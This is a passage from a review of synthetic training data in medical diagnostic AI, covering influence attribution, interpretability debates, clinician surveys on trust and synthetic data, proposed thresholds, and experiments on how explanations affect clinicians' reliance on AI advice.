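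Generated cases make it harder to attribute a prediction to individual training cases, because many of them resemble one another. Suppose a classifier scores a patient by the weighted share of ill people among similar training cases. The weights are 0.5 for each of seven generated ill cases, 0.5 for one real ill case and 1.0 in total for the real healthy cases. The score is 4.0/5.0, or 80%. Removing one generated case lowers it to 78%, so each of the seven seems unimportant. Removing all seven lowers it to 33%. Some of that drop comes from the change in the share of ill cases, which a developer can correct for, but removing one case at a time would miss nearly all of the drop.

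The influence estimates are also unreliable for the networks that read medical images. The formula assumes that training ended at a clean minimum, which is reasonable for logistic regression but not for a deep network. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that the estimates were often wrong for deep networks and depended on factors such as the network's depth and how it was trained.

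Even a perfect estimate would trace a diagnosis only as far as the generated case, and a doctor will also want to know which real patients' data shaped that case. With SMOTE, the developer can identify those patients exactly. With a GAN or a diffusion model, the developer would have to repeat the attribution on the generator, which is a larger network with a less clearly defined error. The developer would also need to keep the training data and be allowed to show it.

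The usual matched comparison of classifiers trained with and without generated cases is a simpler way to test the effect of those cases as a whole. If the developer compares the predictions patient by patient, the results show which patients' diagnoses depend on the generated data, though they don't explain any individual diagnosis.

### Readable models, validation or error-catching

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that developers should use models people can read. She describes an explanation added afterwards as a second, simpler model of the original. It must be wrong somewhere, because nobody would need the original if the two matched exactly, and the user doesn't know where. She adds that for tables with meaningful columns, readable models are often about as accurate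 as opaque ones. The failed scrambling tests support her concern about added explanations.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a pneumonia dataset from which models learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The data showed this pattern only because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Doctors who read the rule could see that it was dangerous, but it would have made a model more accurate when tested on patients from the same hospitals.

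A readable rule helps less when a fault looks medically plausible. If a generator exaggerates a finding, the classifier's rule gives that finding too much weight, but in the right direction, so no reader would object. For images, Rudin's group has developed networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of stored training images. Such a network would come closest to both explaining a prediction and tracing the data behind it, because it could show that the matching example was generated.

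Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, gives more weight to accuracy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), London notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that they still use lithium without fully understanding it. He argues that because medical theories have often been wrong, a plausible mechanism is weaker evidence than a careful test. Insisting on explanation could also harm patients if it means using a less accurate model. By this standard, generated training data needs no special justification if the classifier does well on real patients.

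Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, reach a similar conclusion by examining how explanations fail. A heatmap over a lung shows where the network responded but not whether it responded to anything medically meaningful, and clinicians tend to rely on their own assumptions about that. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation, inside and outside the original hospital, as better protection for patients, though they accept that explanations can help developers find faults in a model.

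DeGrave's audit supports both parts of that view. All five classifiers performed unsatisfactorily on the one collection that none of them had trained on, so external validation alone was enough to reveal a problem. The counterfactuals, unlike external validation, could identify lighting and skin colour as likely causes. Agreement with experts was a poor guide to accuracy, since the app whose judgements best matched the dermatologists' was less accurate than some of the others.

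London's comparison with aspirin is weaker where validation has gaps. A drug trial and a classifier test both apply only to patients like those tested, but a classifier also depends on cameras, scanners and each hospital's habits, which can change without anyone noticing. The ordinary test barely revealed the reliance on black frames, for example. Mikołajczyk and colleagues had to suspect the frames before they could test for them. An explanation can lead researchers to suspect such a feature, but only a test with altered images shows how many diagnoses it affects.

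## Surveys and interviews: what clinicians say they need

Khan and colleagues predicted that medical practitioners would object to diagnostic models trained on synthetic patients, but did not ask any. No known survey or interview study has asked practising clinicians how they view such models. The closest studies asked neurosurgeons about synthetic scans they would read themselves, or researchers and ethicists about synthetic data. Several others asked clinicians what would make them trust diagnostic AI in general. Claims about how clinicians view synthetic training data, favourable or not, are therefore inferences from answers to other questions.

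### Neurosurgeons and synthetic scans

*Clinicians' confidence in synthetic neuroimaging* (Poelman, Bottini and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from a taskforce of the European Association of Neurosurgical Societies. The survey described two algorithms to respondents. One converts an MRI scan of the lower spine into a synthetic CT scan, which shows bone more clearly. The other, a GAN, constructs a CT-like image of the head from two ordinary X-rays. Respondents saw one example of each algorithm's output beside a real CT scan, then rated their confidence in making particular decisions from the synthetic image alone, from 1 (none) to 5 (complete).

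Seventy-two people finished the survey: 44 qualified neurosurgeons, 14 in training, and 14 others, including six medical students and one radiologist. The table groups their ratings. Hydrocephalus is a build-up of fluid in the brain.

| Decision | Rated 4 or 5 | Rated 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spine: diagnose a fracture of a vertebra | 43% | 21% |
| Spine: place screws using a navigation system | 42% | 18% |
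| Spine: operate without a conventional scan | 31% | 38% |
| Head: place a drain using a navigation system | 35% | 44% |
| Head: diagnose or rule out hydrocephalus | 24% | 49% |
| Head: send the patient home | 13% | 60% |

Confidence was lowest for sending a patient home. The survey did not ask why, but one possible reason is that a surgeon who places a drain badly will probably notice, while a patient discharged with undetected hydrocephalus may not see another doctor for some time.

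The gap between head and spine is harder to interpret. Poelman and colleagues told respondents that the head algorithm had missed some cases of hydrocephalus, but gave no such warning about the spine algorithm. Building a three-dimensional head from two flat images is also more ambitious than converting one detailed scan into another. The medians don't show the whole gap. The paper reports a median of 2 for diagnosing hydrocephalus, but the median calculated from its counts is 3, the same as for the fracture.

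In two general questions, respondents rated how far they would trust synthetic images for diagnosis and for guiding an intervention. The median was 3 out of 5 for both. For diagnosis, 33 people chose the midpoint, 21 chose a higher score and 18 a lower one, which suggests indecision more than distrust.

None of these questions concerned training data. Respondents were judging an image that would replace a scan of their own patient, in which an invented or missing detail could mislead them directly. For the same reason, Cohen and colleagues advised doctors not to diagnose from translated scans. Errors in a generated training case can affect patients only through the classifier, which the developer can test. A neurosurgeon could therefore reasonably reject a synthetic CT scan of a patient and still accept a classifier trained on thousands of synthetic scans.

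The answers about what builds confidence are more useful here, because they apply to almost any algorithm. Of the 72 respondents, who could choose several factors from a list, 61 chose clinical studies of the specific question the image is meant to answer, and 50 chose external validation. The variety of disease in the training data was chosen by 46, the size of the training set by 39, and a licence from a well-known manufacturer by only 13. The list didn't include an explanation of how the algorithm reached its output, so the survey can't show whether neurosurgeons would want one.

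### Opinions about synthetic data itself

Wagner, Cabrera and colleagues (2024) asked about synthetic data directly in *Synthetic data and ELSI-focused computational checklists* (ELSI stands for ethical, legal and social implications). They wrote to people whose jobs involved AI or its ethics at 146 American medical schools and hospitals, and 75 answered. Twenty-four said they developed or used AI, and 27 said they were ethicists. The rest chose neither description, though most of them seemed to use AI too, including at least one physician.

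Fifty of the 75 generally preferred real data and one preferred synthetic data. This seems to be only weak support for Khan's prediction, because 40 were at most slightly familiar with synthetic data and 43 had neither a favourable nor an unfavourable opinion of it. The questionnaire did not define the term, and one experienced ethicist admitted not knowing what synthetic data were, adding, "Sounds like research fraud to me!" Wagner and colleagues suggest that the preference for real data may simply reflect unfamiliarity.

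Sixty-two respondents thought the quality of synthetic data might be hard to determine, and 49 thought researchers might not disclose that they had used it. A provenance record would help address both concerns. Most respondents also saw some benefit, and 53 thought synthetic data could "somewhat" address concerns about bias.

Williams, MacArthur and colleagues (2025), in *New ways to use imaging data in cardiovascular research*, put similar questions to people involved in heart imaging research in the UK. Only 22 answered, among them two cardiologists and two radiologists. Eleven were already using synthetic images, eight wanted to, and three thought researchers should not use them at all. Seven worried that synthetic images would introduce or amplify errors and biases, and seven objected that the images were not real. Two raised doubts about trusting models or results based on synthetic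 images. Those two comments are the closest any of these surveys comes to the objection Khan and colleagues described, but they may not have come from doctors.

Most interviews have also been with people in other professions. *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025) is based on 29 interviews with AI developers and specialists in responsible AI. Koul and colleagues cite interviews with experts who feared that, without safeguards, synthetic data might erode trust and let developers avoid engaging with the communities they study.

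### Explanations, accuracy and the form of the question

There is more evidence on diagnostic AI in general, and it seems at first to confirm that clinicians want explanations above all. In *Differences in technical and clinical perspectives on AI validation in cancer imaging*, Chouvarda, Colantonio and colleagues (2025) questioned 49 people working on five European cancer imaging projects, 19 in clinical roles and 30 in technical ones. When asked what makes a model trustworthy, 16 of the 19 clinical respondents chose explainability, the most common choice. Large datasets for training and validation came next, followed by transparency and traceability of data and models, which 11 chose. Technical respondents chose transparency and traceability most often.

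In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed emergency and intensive care staff at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and found even stronger support for transparency. All 57 respondents rated it important or very important, and 45 agreed that understanding an AI system's output increases their trust. Only 27 agreed that AI gives reliable insights.

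But radiologists who discussed the subject at length were less insistent. Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, interviewed 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich, all of whom had used AI. All 18 said saving time mattered, 17 named accuracy and reliability, and 16 said their trust depended on the institution behind the system. Nine raised transparency, by which they meant both how the developers made the system and how it reaches its conclusions. Most said they did not need full technical details. Many compared AI to a CT or MRI scanner, which they understand well enough to notice when something has gone wrong.

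The form of the question probably explains much of this difference. A rating scale lets people call everything important, and at Emory even the lowest-rated practical feature, an intuitive interface, scored 3.9 out of 5. A list limits respondents to the options it offers, so explainability could come first in the cancer questionnaire but not in the neurosurgical one, which didn't include it. In an interview, people can say how much explanation they want, whether they raise the subject themselves or are asked about it. The interviews are therefore better evidence on how detailed an explanation should be, though a sample of 18 radiologists is too small to show how common any view is.

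The explanations clinicians ask for may also not be the ones that would help them. Most clinical respondents to the cancer questionnaire wanted a graphical display of the important features, added after training. The scrambling tests of heatmaps showed how misleading such displays can be. Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues (2026) write in *Is accuracy enough?* that SHAP or LIME scores are unlikely to mean much to clinicians or patients. They think clinicians need to see whether a model relies on features that fit established medical evidence.

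Dunker and colleagues also tested whether telling people that an AI system is accurate is enough for them to trust it. They surveyed 64 staff at Norwegian laboratories that test nerves, muscles and brain activity, including 22 physicians, along with 129 patients. The questionnaire described a technician who examines someone with suspected carpal tunnel syndrome (a trapped nerve at the wrist) and uses an AI system as accurate as a physician to decide that the patient needn't see a specialist. About one in five physicians, only four or five people, would not trust the decision as much as their own, and a similar number were unsure. Some of them may have objected to a technician making a physician's decision rather than to the software.

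In the Emory survey, trust depended on how sick the patient was. Three quarters of respondents would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient on a ward, 47% for a patient who was getting worse, and 44% for a critically ill one. This resembles the neurosurgeons' reluctance to discharge a patient on the basis of a synthetic image. Yet when Darla and colleagues took five physicians and other senior clinicians through a case of septic shock, they were more sceptical about AI for routine first steps, such as initial fluids, than for complicated later ones, possibly because doctors who already know what to do see little use for advice, even if the risk is low.

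### What clinicians ask about training data

Nine of the 18 radiologists wanted to know which patients an algorithm was trained on, three asked about the quality of the data, and three asked about the number of cases. They expected a system to work better if the patients in its training data resembled their own. At Emory, one physician said that AI "is only as good as the data it's trained on", and another worried about colleagues who accept its output without knowing how developers trained it.

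In Norway, 61% of staff would trust a system more if its developers had trained it on Norwegian data, compared with 34% for European data and 6% for data from elsewhere in the world.

Generated cases complicate both of these preferences. If clinicians treat a large dataset as a sign of quality, the fully balanced training set in the earlier example will impress them, because it contains 7,920 ill patients, of whom only 80 are real. A clinician who hears only the total would trust the model for a bad reason, while one who hears both numbers might distrust it more than its test results justify.

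A preference for local patients is also hard to apply when developers have pretrained the generator on outside images. A Norwegian laboratory could truthfully describe a synthetic dataset as based on its own patients, even though the generator learned much of its anatomy from images taken elsewhere. Given the staff's stated preference, disclosing the pretraining would reduce their trust, although the outside images may be the reason the classifier works.

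Clinicians also don't always want to see the word "AI". In interviews at Emory, eight of 11 participants preferred a mock alert that didn't mention AI over one that did, and some said they were tired of the term. Darla and colleagues changed several features of the alerts at once, so the label may not explain the preference. Seven of the 11 preferred an alert with a fuller explanation and a link to the supporting study. Still, the interviews suggest that clinicians would rather look up where a recommendation came from than see a notice about it every time.

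Only one question in these studies was about synthetic data for diagnostic models, and it concerned validation, not training. Chouvarda and colleagues asked whether respondents used only real data to validate a model, and they conclude that clinicians are more reluctant than technical staff to use synthetic data. But a smaller share of clinical respondents (13 of 19, or 68%) than technical respondents (24 of 30, or 80%) used only real data. The groups are too small to show that clinicians are more willing to use synthetic data, but the figures don't support the conclusion that they are less willing.

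### Who answered

People who answer surveys about AI are usually more interested in it than their colleagues, and the way several of these studies recruited participants made this almost certain.

| Study | Respondents | Response | Likely source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poelman and colleagues | 72, mostly neurosurgeons | 132 began; about 7,200 active addresses | 90% did research |
| Wagner and colleagues | 75 AI users, ethicists and others | 10.4% | 96% had advanced degrees |
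| Williams and colleagues | 22, including 4 cardiologists or radiologists | Open to invited researchers | Half already used synthetic images |
| Chouvarda and colleagues | 19 clinical, 30 technical | About 70% | All worked on AI projects |
| Chupetlovska and colleagues | 18 radiologists | 18 of 23 invited | All had used AI |
| Darla and colleagues | 57 surveyed, 11 interviewed | Unknown | One health system; volunteers |
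| Dunker and colleagues | 64 staff, 129 patients | Staff unknown; patients 11% | High interest in AI |

The neurosurgical survey's 72 respondents amount to about 1% of the active addresses it was sent to, not counting people reached through the association's newsletter. Clinicians with no interest in AI probably trust it less than these figures suggest, or have never thought about it. The cancer questionnaire had one of the highest response rates, but that doesn't solve the problem because it went only to people who were already helping to develop AI.

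The samples are also too small for close comparisons. In the cancer questionnaire, the gap between explainability and traceability among clinicians was five people. None of the studies can establish what a typical radiologist or neurosurgeon believes, but clinicians in different specialties and countries repeatedly asked for evidence of performance, and that pattern is more convincing than any single percentage.

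### Too much trust instead of too little

Koul and colleagues raise the opposite concern to Khan's. They define "synthetic trust" as unwarranted confidence in models trained on synthetic data, which arises when people assume that generated datasets preserve the clinical validity and demographic diversity of real populations. They attribute it to people's tendency to overestimate advanced technology, accept automated results without checking them, and welcome data that confirm their expectations. Their example is a hospital with few emergency records of Alaska Natives. If developers fill the gap with synthetic records and never check them against real ones, the resulting model may misjudge this group's needs even though the group appears well represented in the training data.

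Doctors learn to ask whether the patients in a trial resemble their own, but Koul and colleagues think opaque generators make this harder to judge. *Artificial Intelligence‐Generated Synthetic Data in Healthcare* similarly contrasts GANs with older ways of making synthetic data, such as decision trees, whose explicit rules an auditor can trace.

The clinicians' regard for large datasets gives this worry some support, but no survey or experiment backs the claim, so it is an inference, like Khan's. The two claims are compatible because they may describe different people. A developer or researcher who knows about the generated records can overrate them, as in the calculation with ten patients and 1,000 records. A clinician who has never heard of the records can't have beliefs about them, and may trust the model too much or too little for other reasons.

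### The proposed thresholds

Koul and colleagues suggest three measurable criteria. The synthetic data should diverge from the real data by at most 10%, sensitivity should drop by at most 5% in under-represented groups, and the risk of re-identifying a patient should be at most 1%. They give each number as an example, with no source or calculation.

The first limit doesn't specify a measure of divergence. Elsewhere the paper recommends Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper bound and is not a percentage. Total variation distance can be expressed as a percentage, but a 10% limit on it could let a generator leave out a form of the disease that affects one in ten ill patients.

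The limit on sensitivity is well chosen because it concerns how the model performs on real patients in the groups most at risk, but it is very hard to check in each group. If a model's sensitivity is 80%, estimating it to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 250 ill patients from that group. A developer with that many would have less need for synthetic data. It is also unclear from the paper whether the 5% is a relative drop, from 80% to 76%, or a drop of five percentage points, to 75%.

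The proposed 1% privacy limit is much stricter than the 9% that Health Canada and the European Medicines Agency use, according to Kuo and colleagues. Koul and colleagues don't explain why they chose a lower figure.

The paper presents all three criteria as ways to measure synthetic trust, but they describe the data or the model. Trust is unwarranted if it exceeds what the model deserves, so measuring synthetic trust would also require asking people how confident they are or watching what they do. Babu and colleagues' "trust factors" for brain tumour scans also left out people's confidence and behaviour.

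Even if these thresholds were well founded, they would apply only to tables of structured data, such as health records. Koul and colleagues exclude synthetic images and text because the risks and remedies differ. A radiologist therefore can't use the thresholds to judge a classifier for chest X-rays, and most experiments with generated cases in diagnosis use images.

### The proposed safeguards

The article also lists safeguards for each stage of development. For a deployed model, these include automatically rejecting any prediction that depends more than 50% on "synthetic features". The term is unclear, because a clinic patient's features are real and only some of the training cases are synthetic. If the rule refers to training cases, it could reject nearly every diagnosis of illness by a model trained on 80 real ill patients and 7,840 generated ones, however well the model performed.

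Another safeguard requires synthetic data to keep at least 80% of the real data's diversity, measured by principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of measurements that vary most between patients. A rare form of a disease usually adds little to the total variation, so the synthetic data could omit it and still meet the 80% threshold. The article also recommends SMOTE to protect under-represented patients, although SMOTE itself adds synthetic cases.

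Koul and colleagues seem undecided about how much such measures can achieve. In one passage they call synthetic data unfit for high-stakes clinical modelling and suggest labelling it as flawed and using it only for exploratory analysis. But the safeguards are based on the assumption that hospitals will use models trained on such data.

The proposal's documentation requirements are its most practical part, and they need no threshold. Developers would state how they generated the data, how many real and synthetic cases they used, and which patients are missing, such as those with the most advanced stage of kidney disease. They would also have clinicians search the generated records for implausible patients. This documentation would show a radiologist which patients a system learned from. A figure like "10 real, 1,000 synthetic" would also make it hard to mistake the size of the dataset for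 evidence.

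## Decision experiments: how explanations change clinicians' judgement

Surveys record what clinicians say about AI advice, which can differ from what they do with it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, an experiment with mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones, yet accepted half of the wrong ones. Decision experiments measure how much clinicians rely on AI advice by having them diagnose patients with and without it and counting how often they follow it.

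### Raised trust and well-placed trust

An explanation can make clinicians follow a model more often. Whether this helps the patient depends on whether the model is right.

| | Clinician follows the model | Clinician overrides the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | The patient benefits from the advice | Under-reliance: the clinician discards a correct diagnosis |
| **Model is wrong** | Over-reliance: the clinician adopts the error | The clinician catches the error |

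Clinicians who trust a model more follow its advice more often, whether it is right or wrong. Well-placed trust leads them to follow it more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. Clinicians sometimes rely on models too much and sometimes too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, found that 10 of 57 studies described problems such as over-reliance, while in others clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust after seeing a model make a mistake.

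An explanation can raise clinicians' average accuracy without making them better at spotting a model's errors. For example, if a model is right for 80 of 100 patients, and clinicians follow 85% of its right advice and 50% of its wrong advice, they get 68 + 10 = 78 patients right, assuming everyone who overrides wrong advice reaches the correct diagnosis. If an explanation leads them to follow 95% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice, they get 76 + 8 = 84 patients right, a gain of six.

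In a group of patients for whom the model is right only 30% of the time, the same explanation would lower clinicians' accuracy from 60.5% to 56.5%. Training on generated cases could make a model this inaccurate for some patients if the generator reproduced the common form of a disease but missed a rare one.

Wrong advice can be very persuasive even without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

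### A model with a planted bias

In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read about patients with acute respiratory failure, saw their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were to be causes.

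The clinicians assessed two patients without AI, so that the team could measure their own accuracy. For six others, a model rated how likely each of the same three diagnoses was. Three of these cases used an ordinary model, and the other three used one the team had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that influenced the rating.

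The clinicians' own accuracy was 73.0%. The ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them. Heatmaps therefore recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the 11.3-point loss, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The interval includes a recovery of more than half the loss, but it also includes zero, so the experiment gives no good evidence that heatmaps recovered any of it.

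The heatmaps did show the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of patients over 80. To recognise the fault, a clinician had to notice that the heatmap highlighted the bones, guess that the model was using bone density, and realise that bone density was standing in for age. Jabbour explains the failure by saying that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating".

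Each clinician saw only three biased predictions. A doctor who used the same model for months might notice that it predicted pneumonia in nearly every old patient, or might stop looking at the heatmaps.

### Explanations in a dermatologist's terms

Better explanations might help clinicians where heatmaps did not. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that explains its diagnoses in dermatologists' terms. Fourteen dermatologists marked features such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of the lesion on 3,611 images. The classifier learned to detect these features and diagnoses melanoma when it finds at least two of them. Its explanation names the features and outlines them on the photograph. The named features are part of how the classifier reaches its diagnosis, unlike a heatmap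 added afterwards.

The team then had 116 clinicians tell melanomas from harmless moles in three phases. Their average accuracy, with melanomas and moles weighted equally, was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the classifier's diagnosis, and 73.2% with the diagnosis and its explanation. The 0.9-point gain from the explanation could easily be chance. Yet with the explanations, clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12% and their trust in the classifier's diagnoses by 18%.

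Two further results suggest that this trust was poorly placed. When the classifier was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63.0% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them, although the interval for the increase runs from −1.2 to 10.9 points. In the last phase, the screen also showed how certain the classifier was, but clinicians' average trust was almost the same for confident predictions (6.95) as for uncertain ones (6.96).

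A follow-up study partly revised the result on accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images each, first with the AI's diagnosis alone and then with explanations as well. Accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant gain, but less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

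The 2025 paper gives several possible reasons for the difference. Its classifier was more accurate, it showed only the most confident explanation instead of all of them, and participants no longer had to rate their trust and confidence along the way. Practice may also have contributed, because every dermatologist saw the same images a second time with the explanations. Chanda and colleagues doubt this had much effect, since studies show that radiologists remember few of the images they have read.

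The follow-up also tracked the dermatologists' eye movements. Their gaze paused 22.7 times on an image when they disagreed with the classifier, compared with 16.7 times when they agreed. But when the classifier was wrong, the number of pauses did not differ significantly between the two phases. Disagreement seems to prompt closer examination, so a clinician who is inclined to accept a wrong diagnosis may never consider the reasons for it.

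### The explanations clinicians prefer

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of explanation for a different decision, whether a patient with COVID-19 needed a hospital bed. Ten clinicians in Pavia each judged ten real patients. For every patient they saw a ranked list of the features that raised or lowered the predicted risk (SHAP), a small decision tree (AraucanaXAI) and a Bayesian network, which shows the probabilistic links between measurements. They rated each explanation from 1 to 6 for how understandable it was and how much it helped them decide (actionability).

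SHAP was rated highest for both understandability and actionability, and the two ratings mostly rose and fell together. Preferences varied by specialty. Infectious disease specialists chose SHAP 72% of the time, compared with 44% for emergency doctors, who chose the decision tree 36% of the time. One emergency doctor said the tree resembled the flowcharts that emergency doctors already know from memory. The two clinicians who thought aloud during the task spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP list and more than 30 seconds on a tree.

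These ratings are weak evidence of whether the explanations led to better decisions. Bergomi and colleagues chose the patients so that half the predictions were wrong, but the clinicians agreed with 86% of all the predictions. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they also accepted 72% of the wrong ones.

That figure probably exaggerates the harm. The wrong predictions mostly concerned borderline patients, and they counted as wrong because they differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic. Clinicians always saw the correct predictions first, which may have built up their trust, as in the mammography experiment. The study also had no group without explanations, so the explanations may not have caused the agreement. The study does show that clinicians can find an explanation clear and useful while accepting a wrong prediction.

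### Newer trials, and the evidence taken together

The most favourable recent result comes from a randomised trial by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, which gave 101 US radiologists 20 difficult cases each. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone and by 7.2 points over a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

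In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, when both the diagnosis and the accompanying text were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 30.6% with a bare diagnosis, and 80% with a list of five possible diagnoses. The format can therefore make over-reliance much worse. However, these counts don't support the study's conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors, at least compared with a bare diagnosis.

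Some of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The step-by-step format still did better in an analysis that adjusted for this. The figures on wrong advice come from at most seven cases per format, each judged by many radiologists, so a different set of cases might change them.

The table shows how many percentage points clinicians' accuracy changed in each experiment with advice alone, and how much more it changed when an explanation was added. The neurosurgeons' result comes from *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review that rated only eight of its studies, including this one, as having a low risk of bias. The neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, with heatmaps as the explanation.

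| Experiment | Clinicians | Advice alone | Explanation added | Is the added gain significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, ordinary model | 457 | +2.9 | +1.5 | Not reported |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased models | 457 | −11.3 | +2.3 | No |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | 116 | +6.1 | +0.9 | No |
| Neurosurgeons, brain MRI | 35 | +5.2 | +0.8 | No |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2025 | 76 | Not measured | +2.8 | Yes |
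| Spitzer and colleagues, step by step | 101 | +5.0 | +7.2 | Yes |

Reviews have found similar results. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27 articles from medicine and other fields. Adding explanations to AI advice did little to improve performance, the type of explanation made no significant difference, and studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 health professionals each. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline.

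Jackson and colleagues found that explanations can raise or lower clinicians' trust. In two studies, clinicians trusted a model less when its wrong advice came with an explanation. In three others, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Only five of the 45 studies measured attitudes, decisions and performance together, and researchers need all three to tell whether increased trust is justified.

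*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a gain without better judgement, as in the example of 100 patients. With explanations, the share of cases in which participants relied on the AI appropriately rose by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in the other. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, so they were no better at catching errors.

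Citations can have the same double effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians each answer 16 questions, first alone and then with a language model that cited medical sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians also judged whether the citations supported the model's answer, so the team could split the results by that judgement.

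| Situation | A citation seemed to support the answer | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician adopted the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The second row has few cases, and the citations were not randomly assigned. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have read its citations more generously. Still, the citations seem to have led physicians to accept answers, whether or not they were right.

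Experience may help people use explanations well. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues tested 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025). HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that explanations improved lay people's accuracy largely because lay people deferred to the AI. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". The evidence among clinicians is less consistent. In the 2024 melanoma study, the clinicians most involved in dermoscopy gained most from explanations, but the 2025 follow-up found no link with years of experience. In Pavia, more experienced clinicians agreed with the model more often.

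### Noticing a pattern learned from generated cases

None of these experiments used a model that had learned a false pattern from a generator. The closest substitute is the biased models in the respiratory experiment. Those results suggest that clinicians would seldom notice such a pattern, though the likelihood depends on the fault.

Shortcuts are easiest to see when they lie outside the diseased area. If generated melanomas nearly always have a black frame, a heatmap may light up the frame, and a dermatologist has a good chance of recognising it as irrelevant. That is an easier inference than the one from bone density to age. The dermatologist would still have to decide what to do with the prediction, since a framed photograph can also show a melanoma. The 2024 melanoma classifier might avoid the problem, because its training pushed it to focus on the lesion. Its heatmaps were on average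 36 times as strong inside the lesion as outside, compared with 4 times for an ordinary classifier.

That safeguard does not protect against an artefact inside the lesion, such as the grain a generator leaves in its artificial tumours. If the classifier must explain its predictions in terms of dermatological features, the grain might trigger its detector for grey patterns. A dermatologist would then see a familiar sign of melanoma outlined in a plausible place, and the explanation would raise trust in a prediction based on an artefact.

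An exaggerated finding is also hard to spot, because it moves the risk in the direction clinicians expect, and one patient's SHAP list doesn't show that it moves the risk too far.

When a form of the disease is missing from the training data, the gap is the hardest flaw to detect from an explanation, because the explanation describes what the classifier responded to and the classifier never learned the sign. An expert who sees the sign on the scan might notice that the explanation omits it, but a less experienced colleague, who needs the advice more, probably wouldn't.

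Clinicians also see one patient at a time, while all these faults are patterns across many patients. The developer has the generated cases and can compare thousands of predictions, as in the audit of five skin classifiers. Clinicians could be better placed to judge a prediction if the developer told them the relevant fact, such as "the training data contain no real patients with the unpigmented form". Another experiment would have to test whether they would use that information well.

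### An experiment on disclosure

No known experiment has tested how clinicians' decisions change when they are told that a model was trained partly on synthetic patients. The factors that Jackson and colleagues found in their 45 studies include expertise, explanations, the model's certainty and the tone of its advice, but not the origin of its training data. In the closest study, sharing a model's performance figures raised clinicians' trust.

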